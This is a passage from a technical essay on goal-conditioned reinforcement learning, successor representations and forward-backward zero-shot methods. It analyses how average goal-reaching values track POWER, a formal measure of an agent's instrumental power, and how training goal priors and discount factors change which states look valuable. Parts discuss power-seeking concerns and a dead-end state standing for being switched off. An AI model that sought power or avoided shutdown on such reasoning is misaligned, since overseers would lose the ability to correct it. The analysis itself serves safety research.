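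Converting these averages into POWER subtracts the reward for the starting state and rescales the result, which gives 1 for H, 0.94 for the rooms and 0.2 for D. Each state is equally likely to hold the reward, so the conversion subtracts the same amount for every state and the ranking does not change. If some goals were more likely than others, the amounts would differ, and two states with close averages could swap ranks.

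The agreement ends when rewards are dense, meaning that many states give some reward. With independent uniform rewards, H's value is only 1.6 times D's (8 against 5), compared with 4.6 times under single-state goals. An agent stuck in D collects some reward under almost any dense reward function, but under single-state goals it collects nothing four times out of five. Goal-reaching averages therefore penalize dead ends much more than POWER with uniform rewards does.

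It also ends when a reward function combines aims that conflict. Suppose B and C each give a reward of 1 per step. From H, the occupancy value is 9 for goal B alone and 9 for goal C alone, but the agent cannot be in both places at once, so the value for the combined reward is still only 9. The values for single goals therefore do not determine the value of the combination. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, use the average discussed here, with all states as equally likely goals, to represent what an agent might be asked to do later. They justify using only single goals by arguing that more complex tasks often decompose into simple ones. For example, an agent that has avoided breaking either of two vases can also do a task that needs both.

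That argument works when achieving one goal does not use up what the other requires. Suppose the goals are to own a hammer and to own a saw, and one agent has enough money for either tool while another has enough for both. Each goal is equally reachable for the two agents, so averaging over the goals gives the extra money no value. The extra money would have value if the distribution included a reward for owning both tools. Treating complete states as goals would help, because owning both would then be a goal, but many goal-conditioned agents train on partial descriptions such as having collected some wood. For these agents, the average may understate the value of resources, and the pursuit of resources is what worries people about power-seeking.

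Finally, the averages can differ because the agent's policies are imperfect. The equation needs the optimal value for each goal, but a critic in training usually estimates the value of the agent's current policy. Schroecker and Isbell (2020), in *Universal Value Density Estimation for Imitation Learning and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish how well the agent does at a goal when it is trying for that goal from how well one fixed policy would do at that goal. Only the first can equal V*(s, g) for every goal, and only if the agent has learned to act optimally for each one. If an agent has learned every route out of H but none out of the rooms, its average from A is 0.2, the same as from D, even though the door is open.

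*Closeness Centrality via the Condorcet Principle* (2021) compares ordinary closeness in a network, which is based on shortest paths, with a version based on the expected time a random walker needs. In one of its example networks, different nodes rank first under the two measures. Similarly, an unskilled agent can be better off in a place that a skilled agent would rank lower.

### What a greedy policy compares

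A perfect critic could have a large goal-agnostic component that never affects the agent's actions. A greedy policy picks the action with the highest estimated value for the current goal. In a deterministic world, *HIQL* (2023) writes this as moving to the neighbouring state s′ with the highest V*(s′, g). The goal g is the same for every action compared, so the overall mean m and the goal-only part b(g) don't affect the choice. Neither does anything that depends only on the current state, since all the actions start there. *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values* (2021) similarly notes that a learned value function can be wrong by a factor that depends only on the goal without changing the optimal policies.

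The state-only part of the next state's value stays in the comparison between actions, because different actions lead to different states, but it counts only as part of a sum with the interaction. For an agent in A whose goal is A, the state-only part favours moving to H by 0.176 − 0.122 = 0.054. The interaction favours staying by 0.154, so the total favours staying by 0.1, which is the difference between 1 and 0.9. The greedy rule never computes a row average or weights it separately.

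The average can change behaviour only if it influences the agent separately from the rest of the value function. A designer can arrange this, as Krakovna and colleagues (2020) do by adding the average to the agent's reward, with the largest weight that still lets the agent finish its task. Errors in learning could also cause this. If a critic had learned the state-only part correctly but only a third of the interaction, the agent in A would have 0.054 in favour of H and 0.051 in favour of staying, so it would leave a goal it had already reached.

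Contrastive methods train a critic to distinguish states that the agent later reached from states drawn at random. In these methods, a goal-free term can change which action scores highest if it varies between actions. The first critic that Eysenbach and colleagues train has an offset that depends only on the goal, so they ignore it when choosing actions. With a different training objective, the critic can include an arbitrary term c(s, a), which does not depend on the goal but can vary between actions. The highest-scoring action may then not be the one most likely to reach the goal, so they add a penalty that pushes this term towards a constant.

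Sometimes a term that is the same for every goal belongs in the value. *Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) studies robots whose episodes end when they fall or hit a hazard. Standard contrastive training uses only the states before the failure and rescales their probabilities to total 1. An action that leads past the goal into a fall can then score about as well as one that leads to the goal and keeps the robot upright. The paper proves that the correct value is this rescaled probability multiplied by a survival term, the chance that a randomly chosen future moment, with near moments likelier, comes before any failure. The survival term is the sum of the occupancy values over all goals, so it does not depend on the robot's goal. Without failures, it is 1 for every action and has no effect.

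Li and colleagues trained a small extra network to predict the survival term and added its logarithm to the score that the policy maximises. In one task, a simulated humanoid has to reach a target without falling, in episodes of up to 1,000 steps. This change alone raised the average time at the goal from 13.8 to 288.7 steps and the average survival time from 113.9 to 397 steps. The derivation fixes the weight of the term at one. When Li and colleagues increased the weight further, the robots generally survived longer, but whether they spent more time at their goals depended on the task.

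## Successor representations as maps without rewards

In the averages computed so far, the agent can use a different policy for each goal. The result is very different if the agent keeps the same policy for every goal. In 1993 Dayan described the successor representation, a table that records where such an agent spends its time. The table contains no rewards, but multiplying it by any reward function gives the value of every state under that policy.

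### Counting visits

Under a fixed policy the agent moves from one state to another with fixed probabilities. These form a matrix P, each row of which adds up to 1. The matrix P^n gives the probabilities of being in each state after n steps. Adding them up with discounting gives

M = I + γP + γ²P² + … = (I − γP)^−1

where I is the identity matrix. The entry M(s, s′) is the expected discounted time that an agent starting in s spends in s′, with the present moment counting as 1. Suppose the agent in the five-state world picks at random among its available moves, including staying put. At γ = 0.9 its successor representation is as follows (the rows for B and C mirror the row for A):

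| Start | H | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 2.64 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 4.76 | 10 |
| A | 2.16 | 2.53 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 3.89 | 10 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

From H, the agent spends nearly half its discounted time in D, because sooner or later it wanders through the one-way door.

Each moment in s′ earns the reward R(s′), so the value of a state is its row of M multiplied by the rewards and summed:

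V(s) = Σ_{s′} M(s, s′) R(s′), or V = MR

If each step in B gives a reward of 2 and each step in D gives a reward of −1, the value of H is 2 × 0.87 − 4.76, or about −3. A new reward function requires only a new multiplication. Under a fixed policy, the value of rewards in B and C together is the sum of their separate values, which is not generally true of optimal values.

The column for B is the value function for goal B under the occupancy convention, except that the policy ignores the goal. The agent can therefore learn M by temporal-difference updates, one for each column, treating each state in turn as the rewarded one. After a step from s to s′, it updates the entry for every state x:

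M(s, x) ← M(s, x) + η[1(s = x) + γM(s′, x) − M(s, x)]

where 1(s = x) is 1 if s is x and 0 otherwise. The agent is always in some state, so every step supplies a reward for one of the columns. *Shift Before You Learn* (2025) calls this problem reward-free policy evaluation.

A table with a column for every state is impractical when states are camera images or joint angles. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) replaces the states with a short list of features φ(s) that a designer chooses in advance. The successor features ψ(s) are the expected discounted totals of those features. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value is the same weighted sum of successor features. If the example's two features are "in a room" and "in D", the successor features of H are 2.60 and 4.76. These are enough to compute the value of H for any reward that is the same in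 every room and zero in H, but not for a reward in B alone. The method also stores successor features for several policies. For a new reward, the agent takes whichever action has the highest value under any stored policy, and so does at least as well as every stored policy.

Blier, Tallec and Ollivier, in *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values*, generalise the table without choosing features. Their successor measure gives the expected discounted time the agent will spend in each region of the state space, so it works even when the space is continuous and the chance of reaching any exact point is zero. In such a space, a learner rewarded only for reaching an exact target state would never receive a reward. Their update avoids this by treating the agent's current state as a target it has just reached.

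### Why every row has the same total

The totals in the table are all 10, and this holds for any fixed policy in a world where episodes never end. Write **1** for a column of ones. Each row of P sums to 1, so P**1** = **1**, and therefore P^n**1** = **1** for every n. It follows that

M**1** = (1 + γ + γ² + …)**1** = **1**/(1 − γ)

With discount factor γ, every row of the successor representation M sums to 1/(1 − γ), because the agent is in exactly one state at each time step and the step's weight doesn't depend on which state that is. *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values* gives the same total for continuous spaces. Some authors multiply M by 1 − γ so that every row sums to 1.

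If the reward in each state is drawn from the same distribution, with mean μ, the average value of s is Σ_{s′} M(s, s′)μ = μ/(1 − γ), which doesn't depend on s. For uniform rewards it is 5 in every state under any policy. On the scale of POWER it is 1/2 everywhere, the same as the dead end's POWER. Averaging one policy's values over such rewards therefore gives no information about power. The rewards need not be independent, but they must have the same mean in every state, which is one reason the choice of training goals matters.

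The average optimal values were 8 for H and 5 for D. The difference comes from choosing the policy after learning the reward:

E_R[max_π M^πR] ≥ max_π E_R[M^πR] = μ/(1 − γ)

From H, five policies each go to one state and stay there, and each has an average value of 5. An agent that knows the rewards can pick the best of the five, which raises the average to 8. From D, all five policies do the same thing, so choosing among them gains nothing.

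Even one free choice separates the states. Suppose the agent picks its next move to suit its goal and then goes back to moving at random. With the five states as equally likely goals and the occupancy convention, the averages are:

| Policy | H | A, B or C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, whatever the goal | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Best next move for the goal, then random | 3.84 | 2.30 | 2 |
| Best policy for the goal | 9.2 | 8.66 | 2 |

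The result depends on how occupancy is counted. First-arrival values do not count repeat visits, so their totals over goals can differ between states even under a fixed policy. For the random agent, the average first-arrival value over the five goals is 0.50 from H, 0.55 from a room and 0.20 from D. The average is higher from a room than from the hub because an agent in A will probably pass through H soon, whereas an agent in H may fall into D before it visits any room. A critic that estimates first arrivals for one fixed policy can therefore have a goal-agnostic component, though not one that ranks states as POWER does.

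### When episodes can end

The proof also fails if episodes can end, as they do when a robot falls over or a game character dies. Some rows of P then sum to less than 1. If T is the number of steps until the episode ends, the agent collects time only from step 0 to step T − 1, and the row total becomes

E[1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)] = E[(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)]

This total measures survival. It equals 1/(1 − γ) if the agent never dies and shrinks towards 1 if the episode is about to end. Suppose going through the door now ends the episode. The random agent's total is then 5.24 from H and 6.11 from a room, with H lower because it is next to the door. The average value over uniform rewards is half of each total, so even a fixed policy's values now have a shared part. Li and colleagues had to put this total, multiplied by 1 − γ, back into their critic as a survival term for robots that could fall.

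An agent locked forever in a safe cell has the maximum total occupancy even though it can do very little, so the total measures survival under the current policy rather than the ability to do many things. The survival term also depends on the average reward. If rewards average −1, the average value is lowest where the agent survives longest, and if they average zero, the term vanishes. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change how states rank by value when episodes never end, but when episodes can end, it can determine whether longer survival raises or lowers a state's value.

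### One map for many policies

A single successor measure lets an agent evaluate its policy on a new reward, but finding the best policy requires a search over the measures of many policies. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, avoid the search by labelling each policy with the kind of reward it is best for. Their forward-backward method, or FB, is a leading approach to zero-shot reinforcement learning, in which an agent must act on a new reward function without further training or planning. It works as follows:

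1. Give each policy π_z a label z, which is a list of d numbers called the task vector.
2. Train two networks, a forward map F and a backward map B, so that the dot product F(s, a, z)·B(s′) approximates the discounted time π_z spends in s′ after taking action a in s, divided by how common s′ is in the training data. F describes the future of a state, and B describes how agents get to it.
3. Turn a reward function r into a task vector z_r by averaging r(s′)B(s′) over the states in the training data.
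4. The value of π_z under r is then F(s, a, z)·z_r. This is the earlier V = MR, with the sum over states already done in step 3.
5. Let π_z be the policy that always takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z. With z = z_r, this policy takes the best action according to its own value function. No single change of action can improve it, and such a policy is optimal.

Training needs no rewards, only observed transitions and randomly drawn task vectors. It is circular, however, because F and the policies depend on each other.

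An exact version for the five-state world uses d = 5 and leaves out the division in step 2. B(s′) is a list with 1 in the place for s′ and 0 elsewhere, so z_r is the list of rewards. F(s, a, z) is a row of visiting times for the best policy under those rewards. When only room B has a reward, an agent in H that heads for B spends 1 unit of time in H and 9 in B, so F·z is 9. If room C has one too, z has two ones, but the agent still goes to only one of the rooms, so F·z is still 9. Because F changes with z, the method can represent optimal values even when the value for two rewards together is not the sum of their separate values.

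For a single goal g the task vector is B(g), so goal-conditioned value functions are a special case of the method. It also covers tasks that a goal-conditioned agent has not practised. Touati and Ollivier used B(g₀) + B(g₁) to send an agent to the nearer of two targets, and subtracted multiples of B at places it had to avoid. The optimality proof applies only to discounted sums of rewards. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) notes that other objectives may require a policy that randomizes its actions, which the method can fail to find.

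### Reading off average optimal value

If training were perfect, the two networks would be enough to estimate average optimal value. For each of many reward functions drawn from the chosen prior, one would compute z_r and find the highest F(s, a, z_r)·z_r over the actions available in s. The average of these maxima is the estimate. Subtracting the current state's reward and rescaling gives POWER.

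*Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025) shows that under a white-noise prior, where each state's reward is drawn independently from a distribution centred on zero, the task vector z is Gaussian with known covariance. One can therefore sample z directly instead of sampling a whole reward function, which is impossible in a continuous space.

When d is small, the average comes out too low because many reward functions share a task vector. Ollivier proves that the best policy for a shared vector is the one that is optimal for the average of those rewards. That policy is usually not optimal for each of them, and its objective doesn't favor keeping options open while it is unclear which reward applies. Touati and Ollivier note that any reward uncorrelated with B is treated as zero, and that a small d keeps long-range structure but blurs local detail. In a gridworld with d = 25,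 agents often stopped right beside their goal. An average computed from such a map would probably undervalue states whose advantage is a wide choice of nearby places.

Errors in the learned values can also push the average up. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) found that FB overestimates the values of actions missing from its training data for all tasks. In a maze, the predicted values rose as the dataset's size and quality fell, even though the agents scored badly. When Jeen removed every leftward move from the data, FB failed to reach either of two goals, while a variant that lowered the values of unseen actions reached both. Averaging over rewards cannot cancel an error that all the rewards share. The error would become part of the goal-agnostic component, so a state could look powerful just because the data cover it badly.

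The constant row total can be used to check such a map. If episodes don't end, a reward of 1 in every state should give a value of 1/(1 − γ) everywhere, under every policy in the family. Adding a constant to all rewards should raise all values equally, leaving the best policy, and therefore F, unchanged.

### How well the trained maps work

Touati and Ollivier found that FB with a large enough d matched goal-conditioned learners in mazes and in a robot-arm task. FB also learned faster than a goal-conditioned learner with hindsight relabelling in the video game Ms. Pacman, where the goals were 148 screen positions and an episode ended when a monster caught the agent. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, reported that FB reached 85 per cent of the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains on each task's reward, when FB was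 trained on good data. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) extends the approach to a humanoid body.

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) are more doubtful in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* They prove that an exact representation needs d to be at least the number of state-action pairs, which is infinite in a continuous world. With any smaller d, the error in the predicted optimal values is arbitrarily large for some rewards. They also show that, because of the circularity, the standard proof that temporal-difference learning converges does not apply, which leaves open whether FB converges. In a world of three states, where they could compute the right answers, FB still had an error of 0.04 in its visiting times after 100,000 training steps. It also failed a test based on adding a constant to the rewards and rescaling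 them.

Their alternative, one-step FB, learns the successor measure of a single policy, the one that produced the data. Given a reward, it picks the action that would be best if the agent followed that policy afterwards. In the three-state world, all its errors fell below one in ten million within 40,000 steps, though its target was easier to learn. On standard benchmarks it scored higher than FB in eight of ten domains. The margin was wide for a simulated four-legged robot (645 against 246) and small in most of the others. It scored lower than FB for a two-legged walker (379 against 400).

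One-step FB values each action as if the agent chose it freely and then followed a fixed policy. If there are no terminal states and every state's reward has the same mean, these values, averaged over reward functions, are the same in every state. Information about power enters only through picking the best action, which accounts for just the options at the next move. A map can therefore be accurate and useful for control but still be a poor measure of how much an agent could do.

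Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, note that one-step FB is not guaranteed to find an optimal policy. They divide the error of any zero-shot method into error in picking out a policy, error in representing the reward, and error in the learned quantities themselves, and they computed all three exactly in a 104-state gridworld. FB had no reward error. As d grew, its error in picking a policy shrank but its learning error rose, so a larger d does not necessarily make the map more accurate. Methods based on successor features had a different mix of errors but a similar total.

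Some of FB's poor performance comes from step 3, the conversion of rewards into task vectors. Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, report that the standard formula can miss good policies that the trained family already contains, and correct z using stored data. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, prove that the value lost is at most the largest error in the reconstructed reward multiplied by how far the chosen policy's visits differ from the best policy's. Least squares, the usual method for fitting z, targets only the reward error. Tu and colleagues instead adjust z to keep high-reward states ranked above low-reward ones. This raised FB's success rate from 77.5 to 88.8 per cent in one maze task but lowered it from 51.5 to 45.7 per cent in another.

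Scores for the same method vary a good deal between studies. Zheng and colleagues report a 25 per cent success rate for FB in a large maze, while Tu and colleagues report 52.4 per cent, before any adjustment, on what appears to be the same task. On the two-legged walker, FB averages 400 in Zheng and colleagues' tests but 126 in *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses a different dataset. In that study, a better way of representing states raised FB's average to 396.

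The data matter even more when the agent has to collect them itself. In *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues (2026) trained FB for a four-legged robot without any outside dataset, using randomly drawn task vectors to make the robot explore. The robot's behaviour stopped becoming more varied, its performance declined, and it dragged its feet. Steering exploration towards states the robot had rarely visited improved the results, and the learned policies worked on a real robot without further training.

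## How the choice of goals in training decides which states look valuable

In the five-state world, H has an average goal-reaching value of 0.92 and D has 0.2, but these figures assume that all five places are equally likely goals. Suppose instead that D is the goal with probability p, and that H, A, B and C share the remaining probability equally. An agent in D succeeds only when D is the goal, so the average for D is p. An agent in H has value 1 if H is the goal and γ if the goal is any of the other four places, so

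average for H = (1 − p) × (1 + 3γ)/4 + pγ

Comparing the two averages shows that D has the higher one when

p > (1 + 3γ)/(5 − γ)

This threshold is about 0.90 at γ = 0.9 and about 0.56 at γ = 0.5.

The threshold for D to look more valuable than H is high at γ = 0.9. If D is the goal, an agent in H arrives one step late and loses only 0.1. If the goal is one of the other four places, an agent in D loses all the value it would have had in H, which is 0.925 on average. D must therefore be the goal more than nine times as often as the other four places together. At γ = 0.5, a one-step delay reduces the value by 0.5, and D only has to be the goal more than 1.25 times as often.

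Two states swap ranks much more easily when the agent can move back and forth between them. If A is the goal with probability q and the other four places split the rest equally, A overtakes H once q exceeds (1 + 3γ)/(5 + 3γ), which is about 0.48 at γ = 0.9. A dead end can also outrank the hub more easily when the goals are farther from the hub. If every goal, including D, is ten steps from the hub, the hub's average value is 0.9^10, or about 0.35, and D overtakes it once D is the goal more than 35 per cent of the time.

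### Reward priors in the training objective

Zero-shot methods such as forward-backward training depend on a prior over whole reward functions, not just over goals. Ollivier writes the aim of training such an agent as maximising

E_{r∼β} E_{s₀} [V_r^{π(r)}(s₀)]

where β is the reward prior, π(r) is the policy that the agent uses for reward function r, and s₀ is a random starting state. If π(r) were the best policy for every r, this would be average optimal value, averaged once more over starting states. The designer rarely knows which tasks people will set later, so Ollivier analyses priors that assume as little as possible about them. In the table, ρ(s) is the share of the training data that state s makes up.

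| Prior | How to draw a reward function |
|---|---|
| White noise | Give each state an independent, normally distributed reward with mean 0 and variance 1/ρ(s) |
| Smooth (Dirichlet) | Draw normally distributed rewards, but make large differences between consecutive states unlikely |
| Single goal | Pick one state from the data and put a reward of 1/ρ(s) there |
| Scattered goals | Pick several states from the data and put a random weight, positive or negative, times 1/ρ(s) on each |

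The scattered-goal prior is the same as the single-goal prior when there is one goal of weight 1. It approaches the white-noise prior as the number of goals grows, if the weights are normally distributed and suitably scaled.

Under white noise, D always has the lowest average value, zero, because it is the only place where the agent has no choice. The smooth prior reduces the other places' advantage over D, because an agent gains little by choosing among neighbours with similar rewards.

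The factor 1/ρ(s) keeps values from vanishing in continuous spaces, where an agent almost never hits an exact target. It also changes the average over goals:

Σ_g ρ(g) × (1/ρ(g)) × V*(s, g) = Σ_g V*(s, g)

When the reward for reaching a goal is 1/ρ, the goal's frequency ρ cancels out of the average. Suppose that D makes up 95 per cent of the data and the other places 1.25 per cent each. If every goal has a reward of 1, D's average of 0.95 beats H's 0.90. If each goal has a reward of 1/ρ, the reward is 1.05 for D and 80 for each other place. The averages are then 4.6 for H, 4.33 for the rooms and 1 for D, exactly five times the averages for equally likely goals. The threshold calculation therefore applies only to methods that give every goal the same reward.

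Ollivier's paper contains no experiments, but it warns that training with either of the two dense priors, white noise or the smooth prior, can produce specialised features. These methods summarise a reward function with a limited number of features. In training, the policy learns to go where a feature is large, and the feature grows where the policy goes, so the feature becomes increasingly specialised. Ollivier works out the case of a single feature in a world where the agent can get anywhere and stay there, with γ close to 1. The best feature is then nonzero in only two states, and the agent goes to whichever has the higher reward. Smoothing the rewards changes which two states these are, but not how many.

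Narrow features distort average values. Consider the example world without D, where rewards are independent standard normal draws and the feature covers only A and B. At γ = 0.9, the agent's policies have an average value of 5.08 from H, 4.82 from A or B, and 4.57 from C. C has the same connections as A and B, but it looks worse because none of the agent's policies stay there. The single-goal prior avoids this problem, since one feature with a different value in each state is enough to identify the goal. Ollivier suggests mixing priors but says it is unclear how much this would help.

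### Priors hidden in the data

In most goal-conditioned methods, the prior over goals is implicit in the code that picks a goal for each training example. *GTRL* (Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure for recorded data, in which the goal is the current state, a later state on the same path, or a random state from the dataset. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) uses the same three sources but favors nearer states when picking a later one. It relies on the random goals for negative examples, which teach the critic what an agent fails to reach. Agents that gather their own data are instead short of successes early in training, when, as *SUN* notes, their stored experience is almost all failure.

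Each source of goals amounts to a different prior. Suppose the data come from an agent that starts in H and moves at random. Averaging the optimal first-arrival values at γ = 0.9 over the goals from each source gives:

| Goals come from | H | A, B or C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five places, equally often | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Later states on the same path | 0.92 | 0.86 | 1 |
| All recorded states, from walks of 1,000 steps | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.99 |

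The averages for H and the rooms barely change, while D goes from worst to best. With later states as goals, D scores 1 because an agent in D never leaves. With all recorded states as goals, it scores 0.99 because the walker spends only eleven steps on average outside D. With these goals, D overtakes H once the walks are longer than about 115 steps.

A critic with exact values would still give zero for getting from D to B, since the prior changes only the averages of those values. But the critic must train on that pair to learn its value. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that one recent method, which takes both goals and intermediate stops from the same path, gives no training target to any pair of states that no path connects. The estimate for such a pair stays at its initial value or drifts as the network learns about other pairs. In D, the only pair with a target has a value of 1. D's average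 would fall below H's if about a tenth of all goals were drawn equally from the five places.

Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, studied errors of this kind in a small game. The agent crosses a field of lava to collect a sword and a shield. It cannot drop either, so once it has the sword it can no longer reach any state without it. The agents plan by proposing intermediate targets, and in one type of agent about 5 per cent of the proposals were real states that the agent could no longer reach. Training only on later states as goals gives no practice with these unreachable targets. The researchers therefore trained a separate estimator of reachability, drawing half of its goals from the same episode, a quarter from other episodes of the same task and a quarter from the agent's own proposals. Over 20 runs, the estimates for unreachable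 targets became much more accurate, the agents built fewer plans around them, and they did better on unfamiliar levels.

Hindsight relabelling creates another bias when actions have random results. Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, take any finite world and add an action that sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there permanently. They prove that relabelling overestimates the value of this action for every goal, and their learner came to choose it every time. This happens because relabelling turns whatever state the agent lands in into the goal, so the jump always looks like a success.

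In the five-state world, jumping from A gives an agent a one-in-five chance of landing in B, so the jump is worth 0.18 when B is the goal. An agent that learned only from relabelled goals would value it at 0.9, above the 0.81 for walking through H. The jump would therefore look like the best move, even though it removes every future option. Blier and Ollivier also prove that relabelling is unbiased if actions are deterministic and the agent can reach every goal from every state. A one-way door breaks the second condition, so the guarantee does not cover the worlds in which the goal-agnostic component is largest.

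Chowdhury and colleagues find a similar error in methods that join short routes into long ones. In their example, a single action leads with equal chance to a place one step from the goal or to a place ten steps from it. At γ = 0.99 the true value is 0.938, but the method converges to 0.980, the value of the shorter route, and more data does not correct the error. Part of their correction gives less weight to a relabelled goal if the agent could reach it mainly because of a chance outcome. *USHER* (2022) had already used this kind of weighting, which raised success rates in a range of environments with random outcomes.

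Curricula also shape the prior over goals. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) surveys methods that choose goals by the agent's competence or rate of learning, which favours goals of moderate difficulty over trivial or unreachable ones. Other methods favour goals at the edge of what the agent has explored. Matthews and colleagues use a simpler rule and command only goals the agent has already observed, so iron has no value as a means to an iron pickaxe until the agent has held one.

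The list of goals also affects which states look valuable. In the smaller of Matthews and colleagues' two games, 60 of the 136 goals are about which kind of terrain lies next to the agent, with separate goals for left, right, up and down. Another 54 are about holding an exact number of some item, 16 are about nearby creatures, and only 6 are about tools. Uniform sampling therefore gives terrain ten times the weight of tools. Because the item goals require exact counts, an agent with nine pieces of wood meets only one of the nine wood goals, which limits the value of a stockpile.

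### Experiments that change the task distribution

The clearest recent test is by Bendib and colleagues, who changed only how zero-shot agents draw their practice tasks during training. The usual procedure draws a task vector in a random direction. They prove that as the number of features grows, the differences in return between policies on such a task shrink towards zero on average. With many features, most practice tasks therefore give the agent almost no reason to prefer one behaviour to another.

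Their alternative builds tasks from recorded behaviour. They cut random segments out of recorded paths, add up the discounted features along each segment, and use the direction of the total as the task vector. Of all task vectors of the same length, this one gives the segment the highest score. They then fit a smooth distribution to these vectors and sample from it. Across three simulated robots and several ways of learning features, scores rose by 20 per cent on average and improved in 13 of 15 comparisons. With 750 or 1,000 features, agents trained on random directions nearly failed on two of the robots, while agents trained on the new distribution still performed fairly well. Mixing random directions back in generally lowered the scores.

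They also compared different ways of drawing tasks from the same recordings, averaging over five runs:

| Practice tasks come from | Cheetah | Walker | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 464 | 560 | 634 |
| Whole recorded paths | 482 | 488 | 421 |
| Segments of recorded paths | 512 | 579 | 678 |
| A distribution fitted to segments | 579 | 611 | 704 |

The quadruped, a four-legged robot, did much worse with tasks taken from whole paths. Bendib and colleagues explain that it has trouble recovering from a failure, so failures dominate these paths and the tasks made from them are poor training rewards. The random walker that fills its data with D has the same problem. The quadruped's drop is larger than the variation between runs, but its gain from the fitted distribution (704 against 634) is smaller than the spread of 124 around the random-direction score.

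In *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* (2026), the critic takes two goals, the final goal of the episode and a nearer one that the agent is rewarded for reaching. When the rewarded goals were later states from the same path, as is usual in relabelling, the agents learned in only one of the test mazes. Drawing these goals from the agent's current plan worked better, so the usual relabelling method is not reliable for every critic.

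These results show that the prior affects what an agent can do, but most of them are scores on test tasks, which don't measure which states the agent values. Zhao and colleagues come closest to measuring this, because they compared estimated distances with the true ones.

### Is power only a matter of the prior?

Changing where the goals come from can move D from 0.20 to 0.99, but the permutation theorem of Turner and colleagues limits how often a prior can favour D over H. In any family of relabelled priors, those that favour D cannot be a majority. For instance, of the five relabellings of the prior that makes D the goal 95 per cent of the time, only one puts D ahead of H. The theorem therefore offers a reply to a sceptic who objects that H's power reflects the list of goals and has very little to do with H.

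The reply is most useful when there is no reason to expect one relabelling more than another, but training data do give a reason. An agent that enters a dead end stays there, which is why dead ends both offer few options and appear often in the data. The theorem does not apply when goals are relabelled with later states, because it compares two states under one prior, whereas this procedure evaluates each state on the goals that the agent went on to reach from it. Swapping the names of A and D makes no difference, because the dead end is paired only with itself as a goal, so its average is always 1.

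When designers choose the goals deliberately, the bias is usually the opposite. Goals that people want achieved tend to require an agent that can still act, so a sensible list of goals favours H over D even without the theorem. Bendib and colleagues, for example, test their robots on tasks such as standing, walking, running and jumping, and none of the tasks rewards lying helpless on the ground. Leaving H off the list does not remove its value, because H is still a means to the other goals. If A, B, C and D are equally likely goals and H is never one, the average values at γ = 0.9 are 0.90 for H, 0.86 for A and 0.25 for D.

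A designer could make the dead end D, which might stand for being switched off, look as good as the hub H by setting D as the goal often enough. At γ = 0.9, H and D have the same average value when D is the goal about 90 per cent of the time. That would leave little training time for other goals, though a smaller share would be enough if the useful goals were many steps away. The method would also have to give the same reward for every goal, because scaling rewards by 1/ρ would cancel the extra weight on D.

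## How the discount factor changes which states look powerful

The discount factor is another setting that a designer fixes before training, and it also affects how states compare. With the five places as equally likely goals, the average first-arrival value is (1 + 4γ)/5 for H, (1 + γ + 3γ²)/5 for each room and 1/5 for D:

| γ | H | A, B or C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.866 | 0.2 |
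| 0.99 | 0.992 | 0.986 | 0.2 |

D's average is the same for every γ, because an agent there succeeds only when D is the goal. H's lead over the rooms is 3γ(1 − γ)/5, which peaks at 0.15 when γ is 0.5 and falls to 0.006 when γ is 0.99. Over the same range, the rooms' lead over D grows from 0.25 to 0.786. So for a patient agent, it matters little whether it starts in the hub or next to it, but it matters a great deal whether it has gone through the one-way door.

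### Near goals and distant ones

H comes first at every discount factor in this world, but in other worlds the order can reverse as the discount factor changes. Suppose a world has two sealed buildings, one a lobby with four rooms around it and the other a corridor of ten cells. All fifteen places are equally likely to be the goal. An agent can enter at the lobby or at one end of the corridor.

| γ | Lobby | End of corridor |
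|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.133 |
| 0.9 | 0.307 | 0.434 |
| 0.99 | 0.331 | 0.637 |

The lobby has more places close by, but the corridor has more in total, so the corridor overtakes the lobby as γ rises past about 0.78. Bloch and colleagues give the two extremes for decay centrality, the network measure that matches this average. As the decay parameter approaches 0, the score becomes proportional to a node's number of direct links, and as it approaches 1, the score counts all the nodes in the same connected part of the network. Tsakas simulated networks with decay parameters between these extremes. The vast majority had a single threshold. Below it, the top node was one with the most direct links, and above it, the top node was one of the closest to all the others.

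The discount factor γ above which many distant goals outweigh fewer nearby ones depends on the distances. A hundred goals 500 steps away outweigh fifty goals one step away only if γ exceeds about 0.9986.

### POWER from γ = 0 to γ = 1

POWER, the normalised average optimal value, behaves a little differently because it leaves out the current state's reward and rescales the rest. With independent uniform rewards it is 5/6 for H and 1/2 for D at every γ. For A it depends on γ. Write r for the reward in each place. Per future step, the best plan from A earns the larger of r_A, from staying put, and

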